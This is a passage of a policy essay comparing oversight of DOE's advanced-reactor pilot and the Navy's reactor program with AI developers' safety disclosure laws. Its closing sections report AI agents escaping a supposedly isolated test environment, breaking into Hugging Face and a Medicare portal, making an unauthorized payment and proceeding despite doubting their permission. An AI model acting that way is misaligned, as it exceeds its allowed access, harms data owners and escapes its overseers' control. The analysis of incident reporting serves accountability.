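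3. The Atomic Energy Act exempts reactors "under contract with and for the account of" the department. A reactor qualifies if DOE has sufficient control over it and it doesn't produce commercial power.

The second step is the weakest. The companies clearly intend to sell reactors, and one of them, Radiant, has broken ground on a factory that it hopes will make about 50 a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives by Department of Energy* (2026) calls the test-reactor label "legally dubious." But a first prototype is an experiment, and a company still needs an NRC license to sell power.

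The third step is also odd, because DOE has to claim considerable control over these reactors to keep the NRC from regulating them, yet it pays for none of them and leaves each company to manage its own design.

### A regulator that wants them to succeed

DOE chose 11 projects from 10 companies in August 2025. Its Office of Nuclear Energy, which exists to advance nuclear technology, approves each reactor's safety analysis, and the energy secretary personally approves its startup. Seth Cohen, a DOE lawyer, told company leaders in June 2025 that the department's job was "to make sure that the government is no longer a barrier," according to Michigan Public's *Trump's rush to build nuclear reactors across the U.S. raises safety worries*.

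The secretary, Chris Wright, sat on the board of Oklo, one of the ten companies, until he took office. In 2022 the NRC rejected Oklo's application for a reactor because its account of possible accidents had significant gaps. Three Oklo projects entered the DOE program, including a test version of the rejected design. Oklo said that it won its places in an open competition, never stopped working on its safety analysis and would seek an NRC license for the reactor. Nothing public shows that Wright favored Oklo, but the program lets him, a former Oklo director, decide whether the company's reactors may start.

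The Department of Energy's *Authorization Pathway for Nuclear Facilities* (2025) sets out the authorization process. A company first negotiates a contract that sets the requirements it must meet. It then agrees with DOE on how to show that the design is safe, submits a preliminary safety analysis and later a final one, and passes a single readiness review before startup. The stated aim is safety and security with "the minimum requirements necessary." The company may propose alternatives to any requirement, and DOE promises to decide on exemptions within 14 days of a substantially complete request.

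The standard encourages frequent meetings and asks companies to let DOE's reviewers watch their independent design reviews, which probably makes the companies quite open with DOE. The risk is that DOE will be lenient, as with any friendly regulator. Each applicant gets a "Concierge Team" of officials to speed up its application, and every member reports directly to the secretary, who wants the reactors running by a fixed date. About 30 experts were reviewing the designs in December 2025, and the Office of Nuclear Energy had asked universities for volunteers the month before.

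### Rules that only the companies had seen

DOE has two kinds of safety rules, federal regulations and internal "orders." It must publish proposed changes to regulations and take comments on them, but it can change orders on its own, although it has traditionally posted them in a public database.

In January 2026, NPR reporter Geoff Brumfiel revealed that DOE had rewritten its orders for the new reactors and given them to the companies but not to the public. His article, *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), described more than a dozen of them. NPR requested the orders under the Freedom of Information Act, and about a month after the story, DOE told NPR that it had posted them on its Idaho office's website. DOE said it had shared early copies as part of an "iterative effort" to develop the new framework, but the copies NPR had seen were labeled "Approved"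 on their covers and were not marked as drafts (*Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public*, 2026). At least two of the orders date from August 2025, so the companies had approved rules for about half a year before the public could read them.

DOE could post the orders as soon as someone pressed it to, so national security doesn't explain the delay. The legal difference between orders and regulations explains it better. In the same month as Brumfiel's story, DOE proposed to drop some worker-safety standards, such as those for welding and respiratory protection, to speed up the same program. Those standards were in the Code of Federal Regulations, so DOE had to publish the proposal before adopting it.

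Trump also ordered the NRC to rewrite its rules. His May 2025 order asked for proposals by 23 February 2026, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a think tank that favors advanced reactors. The NRC's rules may end up as permissive as DOE's, but the agency has to publish its proposals first, so opponents can read them and object before the rules take effect.

### What DOE cut

DOE removed more than 750 pages, about two-thirds of the originals. These were among the main changes:

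| Subject | Old orders | New orders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Seven directives, over 500 pages | One order of 23 pages |
| Radioactive discharges into public sewers | Prohibited, with limited exceptions | "Should be avoided" |
| Protecting water supplies from discharges | Best available technology | No such requirement |
| Radiation exposure | As far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable | Within the legal limit |
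| Critical safety systems | A named engineer responsible for each | No such requirement |
| Worker's dose that can lead to a formal accident investigation | Twice the legal limit | Four times the legal limit |

The security cuts removed detailed requirements for firearms training and emergency drills, as well as limits on guards' working hours. DOE also softened restrictions on discharges to groundwater and reduced record-keeping. Wright formally approved the end of the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle in January 2026, but DOE had begun removing it from the orders the previous August.

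The radiation dose that can prompt an investigation rose from 10 rem to 20, or from two to four times the 5 rem a nuclear worker may legally receive in a year. The Department of Energy's *Accident Investigations* (2025) lets the assistant secretary for nuclear energy, whose office authorized the reactor, decide whether to appoint an investigation board. A dose above the threshold is a reason to appoint one but doesn't require it. Another criterion is $20 million of damage to federally owned property. The loss of a private company's reactor wouldn't meet it, although fuel damage from an unplanned surge in power would count separately.

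The rules are better once DOE appoints a board. Its members must be federal employees from outside the chain of command responsible for the reactor, any member can write a dissent, and DOE must publish the final report within seven days of accepting it.

Smaller events, including most precursors, come under a separate order, the Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear Energy Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2025). A company has two hours after discovering an event to classify it, four more hours to notify DOE's representative, and two business days to send a written notice. The order gives the deadline for the final report as 90 days in one part and 60 in another.

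The reports go to DOE, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish them, whereas the NRC posts online most of the telephone reports it gets from the plants it regulates. This may not be new, because DOE's 2017 order also directed reports to the department. The duty to spread lessons is also weak, because DOE's field managers must only "consider whether" reports from elsewhere are reaching the companies they oversee.

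Accident risks also became harder to look up in advance. The National Environmental Policy Act normally requires federal agencies to study a project's effects in public, which for a reactor typically includes a written assessment of what an accident could do. In February 2026 DOE created an exclusion from this requirement that companies can request for advanced reactors, arguing that their safety features, fuel and small radioactive contents limit the harm from any release. DOE said it would still review each reactor's environmental effects, drawing on earlier studies of similar technology, according to NPR's *The Trump administration exempts new nuclear reactors from environmental review* (2026).

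### For and against

DOE says that the rules it cut were unnecessary and that safety hasn't suffered. Some independent experts partly agree. Kathryn Huff, who ran the Office of Nuclear Energy under President Biden, thinks the rule on keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable is worth reconsidering, because regulators have often applied it too strictly. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer, points out that a smaller reactor has a less severe worst case. Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, considers the environmental exclusion appropriate for some of the reactors and doubts that public comments on environmental studies change much. Isaiah Taylor, founder of Valar Atomics, one of the ten companies, argues that the NRC isn't built for research and that engineers learn about safety by turning reactors on.

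Critics object to the looser safety rules on different grounds. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the designs have existed mostly on paper, so there is too little operating experience to justify lighter rules. He also worries that some use more highly enriched uranium, which is more attractive to thieves, just as DOE is relaxing security. Christopher Hanson, who chaired the NRC until Trump fired him in 2025, says it is harder for companies to know how to comply with vague rules than with the earlier detailed ones. Tison Campbell, a former NRC lawyer, thinks companies that follow the looser orders could break laws that still apply, such as the Clean Water Act.

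The critics have a much stronger argument on secrecy. A lighter rulebook for small reactors may well be sensible, but that doesn't justify keeping it secret. The need to consult companies could explain why they saw drafts, but not why DOE withheld the approved orders from the public. Huff said the changes clearly loosened the rules and deserved public discussion, and asked why the public couldn't see what DOE had already shared with the companies.

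### Five startups and no reported incidents

Five reactors had reached criticality by early August 2026:

| Reactor | Company | Date | Place |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark-0 | Antares Nuclear | 4 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Ward 250 | Valar Atomics | 18 June | San Rafael Energy Lab, Utah |
| Unity | Deployable Energy | 30 June | Idaho National Laboratory |
| Aalo-X | Aalo Atomics | 4 July | Idaho National Laboratory |
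| Groves | Oklo | 5 August | Lockhart, Texas |

DOE declared Trump's goal met on 1 July, but its count included Unity, which was part of a related DOE initiative called Launch Pad, according to Nuclear News' *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4* (2026). Aalo's startup then brought the number of reactors started under the pilot program itself to three. Trump had ordered a program outside the national laboratories, but of the reactors started by the deadline, only Valar's was outside them.

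No incident at any of these reactors seems to have become public, but that is only somewhat reassuring. DOE described at least the first three startups as "zero-power" tests, which produce almost no heat, so few dangerous fission products build up in the fuel. Valar's reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat by late June, according to *Red, white and glowing blue* (Brumfiel, 2026). A large power reactor produces about three million kilowatts. The reactors also haven't run for long, and DOE could receive a report of a minor event without telling anyone else. The absence of posted event reports would be considerably more reassuring at an NRC plant.

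The public can now read the rewritten orders, standards and policies on the Department of Energy's (DOE) Idaho website. DOE also has a page for the program with press releases, the original call for applications and a recording of an industry briefing. The page's lists of announcements and resources don't include any company's safety analysis, which an outside engineer would need to judge whether DOE was right to approve a reactor.

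Those analyses could also affect commercial licensing. The NRC has agreed to create a faster route to a commercial license for designs that DOE has authorized and tested, and says that if DOE's analysis is sound it "will build on that work, not repeat it." Camacho (2026), in *Nuclear regulators spell out role in DOE, Pentagon reactor reviews*, reports that the NRC lent DOE about a dozen staff and that NRC guidance lets its staff observe DOE's reviews, ask questions and submit input. The independent regulator therefore learns about the designs early, but it can't order changes at that stage. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the NRC under President Obama, wants it to do its own analysis before companies build dozens or hundreds of these reactors. If the NRC relies on DOE's analysis instead, outsiders will be able to check the reasoning only if one of the agencies publishes it.

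## The US Navy's reactor program

The US Navy was running reactors without an NRC license long before DOE's start-ups. Its program is state-owned, serves the military, keeps most of its technical rules secret and enforces its own safety standards. Mayak, Windscale and the American weapons plants shared those features in the 1950s, and officials withheld safety information at all of them. Yet the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) reports more than 7,600 reactor-years without a reactor accident (a reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year). That record is the strongest evidence that a secret government program can be safe, although most of it comes from the program itself.

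### One office for everything

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain who had studied reactors at the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory, founded the program in 1948. He held posts in both the Navy and the AEC, so he oversaw both the ships that needed reactors and the laboratories that designed them. The first nuclear submarine, *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. Rickover ran the program until 1982.

The office he built, Naval Reactors, is responsible for each reactor from initial research to disposal, and it selects and trains the crews. The designers and the people who supervise the operators answer to the same admiral. In the Soviet Union, one ministry designed the RBMK reactor and another ran most of the plants that used it, which is why Chernobyl's managers knew so little about the accident at Leningrad.

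President Reagan formalized this arrangement in Executive Order 12344 on 1 February 1982, as Rickover was leaving, and Congress later made it law. The director is a four-star admiral with an eight-year term, the longest in the armed forces, according to NASA's study of the program (2003). A director who expects to stay that long can't easily leave a problem for a successor. But directors can leave early, as John Richardson did in 2015 when he became head of the Navy after about three years.

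The legal arrangement also leaves the program largely free of outside control. DOE's safety orders generally let the director decide how to apply them, and Congress excluded the program from the Safety Board's oversight. The NRC and its advisory committee review classified safety analyses for new reactor designs, but they don't license the reactors or inspect the ships.

The program's director personally interviews every officer who applies to operate a reactor and makes the final decision. Recruits then spend 24 weeks in the classroom and another 24 training on a working reactor before they join a ship. Companies run the program's laboratories under contract, much as they run the weapons plants, but NASA found that the laboratory contracts paid a fixed fee with no bonuses. At Rocky Flats, DOE had paid bonuses to a contractor with serious safety problems.

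### What happens to a small fault

Crews must report any departure from normal operating conditions, including poor performance by equipment or people. Staff on the ship or at the site describe what happened and propose a way to prevent a repeat, and engineers at headquarters review both. The director gets a copy of the report, as do other organizations in the program so that they can look for the same fault.

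In 1991, GAO's auditors read more than 1,700 of the roughly 12,000 reports that staff had written at the program's nine land-based reactors since they started up. Most were about minor problems such as blown fuses, loose wires and trainees' mistakes. That is reassuring, because staff who report a blown fuse will probably also report a more serious fault such as a stuck valve. But the auditors' review could not cover incidents that nobody had reported.

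The director also hears from people outside the normal chain of command. The captain of a nuclear-powered ship writes to him every three months, or monthly while the ship is in for maintenance, and the heads of field offices write every two weeks.

The program also has a formal process for settling disagreements. When an engineer at headquarters drafts a technical decision, specialists whose work it affects must agree to it, and the director receives a copy on pink paper. If the engineers can't settle a dispute, the objectors write a dissent and the director considers both sides. Under these rules, a dispute like the one that held up Babcock & Wilcox's warning before Three Mile Island should reach the director. The weakness is that safety then depends on the director's judgment, because the program's safety section has no veto.

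### The published record

The program publishes annual reports on radiation doses, the environment and workplace safety. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) puts the total dose in 2025 at about 2 percent of the 1966 peak, although more nuclear-powered ships are in service now. The Navy adopted a limit of 5 rem a year in 1967, 27 years before it became the federal limit. It still requires doses to be as low as reasonably achievable, the principle that DOE dropped for its start-ups.

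| Subject | What the program reports | Outside checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reactor accidents | None | NRC review of new designs |
| Workers' doses | Nobody above 2 rem in a year since 1979 | A federal health institute at one shipyard (1983); GAO at the land sites (1991) |
| Long-lived gamma radioactivity released within 12 miles of shore | Under 0.002 curies a year since 1971 | Environmental Protection Agency surveys, most recently in 2005; some state monitoring |
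| Small faults at land-based reactors | About 12,000 reports by 1991 | GAO read more than 1,700 of them (1991) |

The check most relevant to openness came in 1983, when the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health examined Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine and judged the chance of unreported accidents or undocumented doses extremely small. But it covered only one shipyard, more than forty years ago. Naval Reactors has its own full-time auditors at each shipyard, and they report to its director.

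State officials depend partly on the Navy's discretion to learn of events in its reactor program. *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026) describes a policy of close cooperation with them. It reports that no event in 2025 had radiological effects on the public, and that the Navy notified states "when inquiries showed public interest" in whether an event had such effects. A state that doesn't know to ask might therefore not be told.

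The program doesn't publish its internal fault reports. Even if it did, the public couldn't use the totals to follow a trend, because counts from different decades can't be compared. As performance improved, managers expanded the definition of a radiological "incident" to include smaller and smaller faults, which makes sense for engineers who want to keep learning.

The program discloses its radiation injury claims but leaves some out of its main table. The table lists 1,902 claims over the program's history, of which 73 succeeded. Since 2023 it has excluded new claims to the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the Navy thinks the department is granting them without scientific justification. To its credit, the Navy explains the omission and gives the figures for 2025 alone in a footnote, which lists 1,640 claims and 128 awards. The Navy may well be right about the science, since 89 percent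 of the people behind these claims had lifetime doses below 1 rem. But it also considers the earlier 73 awards unjustified, and it included those in the table.

A serious reactor accident would be hard to hide for decades. The program has trained more than 158,000 operators, and its ships visit over 150 foreign ports. The claim of no reactor accidents is therefore probably true. Smaller failures do occur, and some have become public:

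- In 2007 the Navy relieved the captain of the submarine *Hampton* after examiners found that sailors had skipped daily checks of the reactor's water and falsified the records.
- In 2008 it disclosed that the submarine *Houston* might have been leaking tiny amounts of radioactive water for about two years, including during visits to Japan.
- In 2014 a sailor reported cheating on qualification exams at the reactor training site in Charleston, South Carolina. It had gone on for at least seven years, and the Navy expelled at least 34 people.

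Naval Reactors announced the Charleston cheating within days of learning about it. But its audits had missed cheating in a training program that it counts among its main safeguards.

### The *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

On 10 April 1963 the submarine *Thresher* sank during a deep dive east of Cape Cod, after nine months in Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's court of inquiry thought that a pipe had probably burst and sprayed water on electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor. Without the reactor, the crew could not drive the submarine upward, and the system for blowing water out of its ballast tanks was too weak at that depth. Shipyard inspectors had tested 145 of the submarine's brazed pipe joints and found about one in seven below standard, but the yard sent it to sea without testing the rest.

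The program doesn't count the sinking as a reactor accident, because the reactor wasn't damaged before the submarine sank. That is a reasonable definition, but a reactor shutdown probably contributed to the crew's deaths.

Within two months the Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, known as SUBSAFE. It covers the parts that keep seawater out and bring a submarine back up after flooding, while Naval Reactors remains responsible for the reactor. The Navy limited how deep each submarine could dive until engineers recertified it. Builders must keep written proof, such as a weld's test results, that each critical part meets the requirements. From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which didn't have SUBSAFE certification.

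SUBSAFE also divides authority. The manager who has to deliver a submarine on time can't waive a safety requirement without approval from the engineers responsible for it and from a separate office that checks compliance. The system still depends on honest records. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength tests on steel castings for submarines. The fraud came to light when a colleague in the laboratory noticed altered records.

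### Why the *Columbia* investigators chose the Navy

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) presented Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE as models for NASA, along with the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets before launch. The board was investigating the breakup of the space shuttle *Columbia* on 1 February 2003, which killed its seven astronauts. Insulating foam had struck the shuttle's wing during launch, and managers had turned down engineers' requests for pictures of the damage.

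The investigators' main argument was about who controls safety requirements. A shuttle program manager had to weigh cost, schedule and safety together, and could waive requirements fairly easily. In the Navy programs, engineers who weren't responsible for cost or schedule controlled the requirements. The investigators also admired Naval Reactors for expecting managers to look for objections when nobody raised any, whereas dissenting engineers at NASA had trouble getting a hearing. Naval Reactors had trained more than 5,000 people in a seminar on the 1986 loss of the shuttle *Challenger*. Senior NASA managers attended its 143rd session in May 2003, three months after the loss of *Columbia*.

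Naval Reactors was far more secretive than NASA but apparently much better at hearing bad news from its staff. NASA launched shuttles on live television and had a standing outside safety panel, yet its managers didn't act on their own engineers' concerns. NASA and the Navy belong to the same government, so ownership can't explain the difference, and neither can openness to the public.

Much of the evidence about the Navy's reactor program came from the Navy itself, so conclusions drawn from it are tentative. The *Columbia* investigators cited NASA's exchange with the Navy, and NASA's team had learned about Naval Reactors mostly from meetings with its officials and from the *Challenger* seminar. Naval Reactors' director of reactor safety signed the resulting report to verify its accuracy. Harold Gehman, who chaired the *Columbia* investigation, was a retired Navy admiral. GAO's reading of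 the fault reports is better evidence, although it covers much less.

### The Soviet navy, and a comparison closer to home

The Soviet navy also ran secret, state-owned reactors without an independent regulator, and its safety record was very poor. In July 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost cooling and had no backup system. Sailors improvised one in the radioactive compartment, and eight of them died within weeks.

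On 10 August 1985, workers at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, were lifting the lid of a newly refueled submarine reactor because its seal had leaked. A passing boat's wake rocked their floating crane, which raised the lid too far and pulled out the control rods attached to it. The reactor surged in power and exploded, killing ten people. The authorities kept the accident secret until the 1990s. When Chernobyl exploded less than nine months later, its operators knew nothing about the accident at Chazhma Bay.

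Different political systems can't fully explain the contrast between the two navies, because Naval Reactors also looks very different from the American weapons plants. Both are secret and self-regulated, use contractors, and now belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration. But DOE relied on its contractors to find safety problems at its weapons reactors, whereas Naval Reactors' own headquarters engineers, about 300 of them in 2003, made the major technical decisions. The weapons plants also had production quotas. Rickover's crews slept a short walk from the reactor, so everyone aboard had a strong interest in its condition.

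### Fifty-seven years for the *Thresher* papers

Internal transparency doesn't seem to have made the Navy open with outsiders. More than half a century after the *Thresher* sank, the public could read only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony from the inquiry, according to the U.S. Naval Institute (2020). Some of the withheld testimony came from hearings that reporters had attended.

The Columbian's *Retired captain brings Navy's worst sub disaster back to the surface* reported that the Navy promised in the late 1990s to review the papers for release. In 2012 it announced that it had nearly finished but wouldn't release anything. The Day's *Retired submariner hopes to shine new light on sinking of the Thresher* reported that the Navy argued in a memo that publication would add little to the historical record and would be "unnecessarily traumatic" for the families.

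James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, asked for the papers in April 2019 and sued in July. In February 2020 a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ordered the Navy to start releasing them in monthly batches. McFadden said he normally deferred to the government in such cases but thought it was being overly cautious. The releases began that September, and the Navy eventually published all the testimony with some redactions. By May 2024 it had also released internal correspondence from Naval Reactors.

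The Navy had some legitimate secrets to protect, such as how deep its submarines can go. The concern for families is less persuasive, since Bryant wanted the papers partly for their sake. The secrecy also hindered teaching within the Navy. Bryant said in USNI News' *Panel* (2021) that submarine safety instructors can now take the documents home and use them in class. The Navy had taught the lessons of the *Thresher* since the 1960s, but outside engineers couldn't check whether they were the right ones. Bryant's team now links the apparent cause to the submarine's greater operating depth.

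The Navy as a whole held these papers, so Naval Reactors isn't solely responsible for the delay. The delay is still the best indication of what would happen after a serious accident aboard a nuclear-powered ship. People inside the Navy would probably learn a great deal quickly, while everyone else might wait decades to find out.

### What others can copy

Seven directors have followed Rickover, and none has reported a reactor accident, so the record doesn't depend on him. His successors kept the interviews, the letters and the written dissents. His personal power also had a downside, and in 1985 the Navy censured him for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, which built submarines for the program.

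Any operator could adopt compulsory reporting of small faults, written dissent and contracts without production bonuses. A long fixed term for the director would need legislation. Some advantages are harder to reproduce, such as reactors of broadly similar design, suppliers who depend on one customer, and the power to turn away almost anyone. Naval Reactors also relies on its director to settle disputes, so an organization that copied it would need a director with the technical knowledge to judge them.

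Hiring people from the program has had mixed results. INPO's first president had been the first captain of the *Nautilus*. INPO's visiting teams, backed by the NRC, are probably the most successful adaptation of the Navy's methods. The retired admiral who vouched for TVA's Watts Bar plant in 1986 also came from the nuclear submarine force. James Watkins, another retired admiral who had worked for Rickover, became energy secretary in 1989 and sent "Tiger Teams" of inspectors into the weapons plants. They found thousands of problems, but DOE continued to regulate itself after Watkins left in 1993, and energy secretaries seldom stay for eight years.

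## What private AI developers disclose about safety today

Private companies build the most capable American AI models, so a government takeover would improve openness only if the government were more open than the companies are. In 2026 the companies disclosed quite a lot about safety, though often months late and mostly by choice. No American agency licenses AI developers or stations inspectors at their offices, as the NRC does at power plants. The closest substitute is a set of new laws that require the companies to report on themselves.

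### The reporting laws

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model, and its heaviest duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. A company of that size must:

- publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk, and then follow that framework
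- publish a report with each new model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part in them
- report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger
- send the same office regular summaries, normally every three months, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally

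The law also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Only the state attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the top group. The NRC proposed a fine more than five times as large after the corrosion at Davis-Besse.

The public can read the frameworks and the model reports, but not the incident reports or the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must limit the internal-use summaries to staff with a "specific need to know", much as classification restricts access to information at the weapons plants. Anyone can file an incident report through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but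 only officials can read the reports. The legislature reasoned that releasing a report might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That makes sense while a security hole is still open, but it's a weaker reason after the company has fixed the problem.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code of practice) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
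| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public learns of incidents | A yearly anonymized summary, starting in 2027 | Yearly reports from a new oversight office | No general duty to publish |

New York's law put no duties on anyone in 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed in March 2026, follows California's law more closely but keeps a much shorter reporting deadline (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).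 Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, written before the March amendments, described an oversight office that would register developers and charge them fees to fund its work. A regulator with its own income and rulemaking power would be more like the NRC than anything California has. Illinois enacted a similar law with some additional requirements in mid-2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026).

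European rules require developers of the riskiest general-purpose models on the European market to report serious incidents to the Commission "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines. Signatories have two days to report that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must also give the Commission a detailed safety report on each of these models, but they have to publish a summary only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, a much heavier penalty than California's.

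The federal government has actively opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act (National Law Review). But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and California was still adding to its rules in November 2026. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever they are, so a few large states may end up setting national policy.

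SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government." These exceptions matter little while developers sell mainly to the public, but they would matter a great deal if the federal government owned the developers.

### A break-in that nobody had to report

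In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had been testing these agents in an environment it believed was cut off from the internet. It announced the incident on 21 July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

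California officials said the break-in didn't meet SB 53's threshold for a report, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law's definition of a critical safety incident makes that unsurprising. It covers:

1. theft of or tampering with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, if somebody dies or is injured as a result
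2. loss of control of a model, with the same condition
3. actual harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is much less serious than injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

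SB 53's reporting rule misses most precursors to accidents. Most of its definition of a reportable incident requires that someone was hurt, whereas the NRC's rules mainly cover failures of equipment or people. The valve that stuck at Davis-Besse in 1977 hurt nobody, so a reactor law with SB 53's threshold wouldn't have required a report of it, though it was the best warning anyone had before Three Mile Island. Of SB 53's four categories of incident, only deception of the developer could cover a warning before any harm, and even then the company must first make a judgment about catastrophic risk.

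OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It suggested requiring developers to monitor their most capable models for potential serious incidents during training and testing, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту*). Monitoring would help, but without a lower threshold for reporting, a company could notice many near misses and not have to report any of them to the state.

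In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a way to certify independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety risks (Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*). Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) says that these organizations will review models and make recommendations, so they will have roughly the advisory role that the Safety Board has at the weapons plants. The order cited the rogue agents and directed state agencies to draft stricter safety rules, including a "kill switch" requirement from a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 November the state published next steps toward mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*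 (2026)).

There is a decent argument for starting with disclosure anyway. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, argues that regulation should begin with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a similar approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the government checks it. The paper adds that California still has to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the paper's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works for the state office that receives the reports.

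### What OpenAI put on its website

Most of what the public knows about AI incidents in 2026 comes from a page that OpenAI was not legally required to publish. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company adopted a framework for disclosing unauthorized actions by its agents. It published the first six reports in September (Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), while also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

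By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had discovered or disclosed them only months later. The four newest entries dated from June, and OpenAI hadn't known about three of them until August or September. In one, an agent made an unauthorized payment on 26 June, which OpenAI discovered in September and disclosed in mid-October.

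The entries are fairly candid. Some quote the agent's written reasoning, including passages where it questioned whether it had permission and went ahead. In one, OpenAI admits that the automated grader of the agent's work didn't consistently flag the behavior. But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, how serious to call them and whom to name. It rated two of the four newest cases "critical". One of those involved a government website that OpenAI didn't identify, and the company didn't immediately answer when Forlini asked which government ran it.

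Much of the delay came from OpenAI not knowing what its own agents had done. It said it had since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic, so it evidently hadn't been monitoring all of it before. The delay seems to be shrinking, because an incident of 6 October appeared on the page within ten days. SB 53 gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time. The NRC's deadlines also depend on somebody noticing, but a reactor shutdown is much harder to overlook than the actions of one agent among thousands.

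The Australian government also learned of a breach late. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but the government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." If OpenAI discovered this breach as late as it did the other June incidents, it may have told the government soon after finding out. Even so, the government was unaware of the breach for about three months, and it would have wanted to start looking for damage on the first day.

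OpenAI's page also doesn't show whether its agents misbehave more than its rivals' agents do, for the same reason that raw incident counts are a poor way to compare reactor operators.

### California goes to court

A lawsuit gave the clearest sign of how much the page leaves out. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation of OpenAI in September, served it with a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of losing control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 public.

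If both figures are right, the public heard about roughly a third of the incidents. The gap might be less damning than it sounds, because the figures come from one side of a court case, investigators may have used a broader definition than OpenAI's page does, and the remaining incidents might be trivial or still under review. But nobody outside could have guessed the larger number without the subpoena. An attorney general can demand a company's files and publish the count, as GAO does with federal departments.

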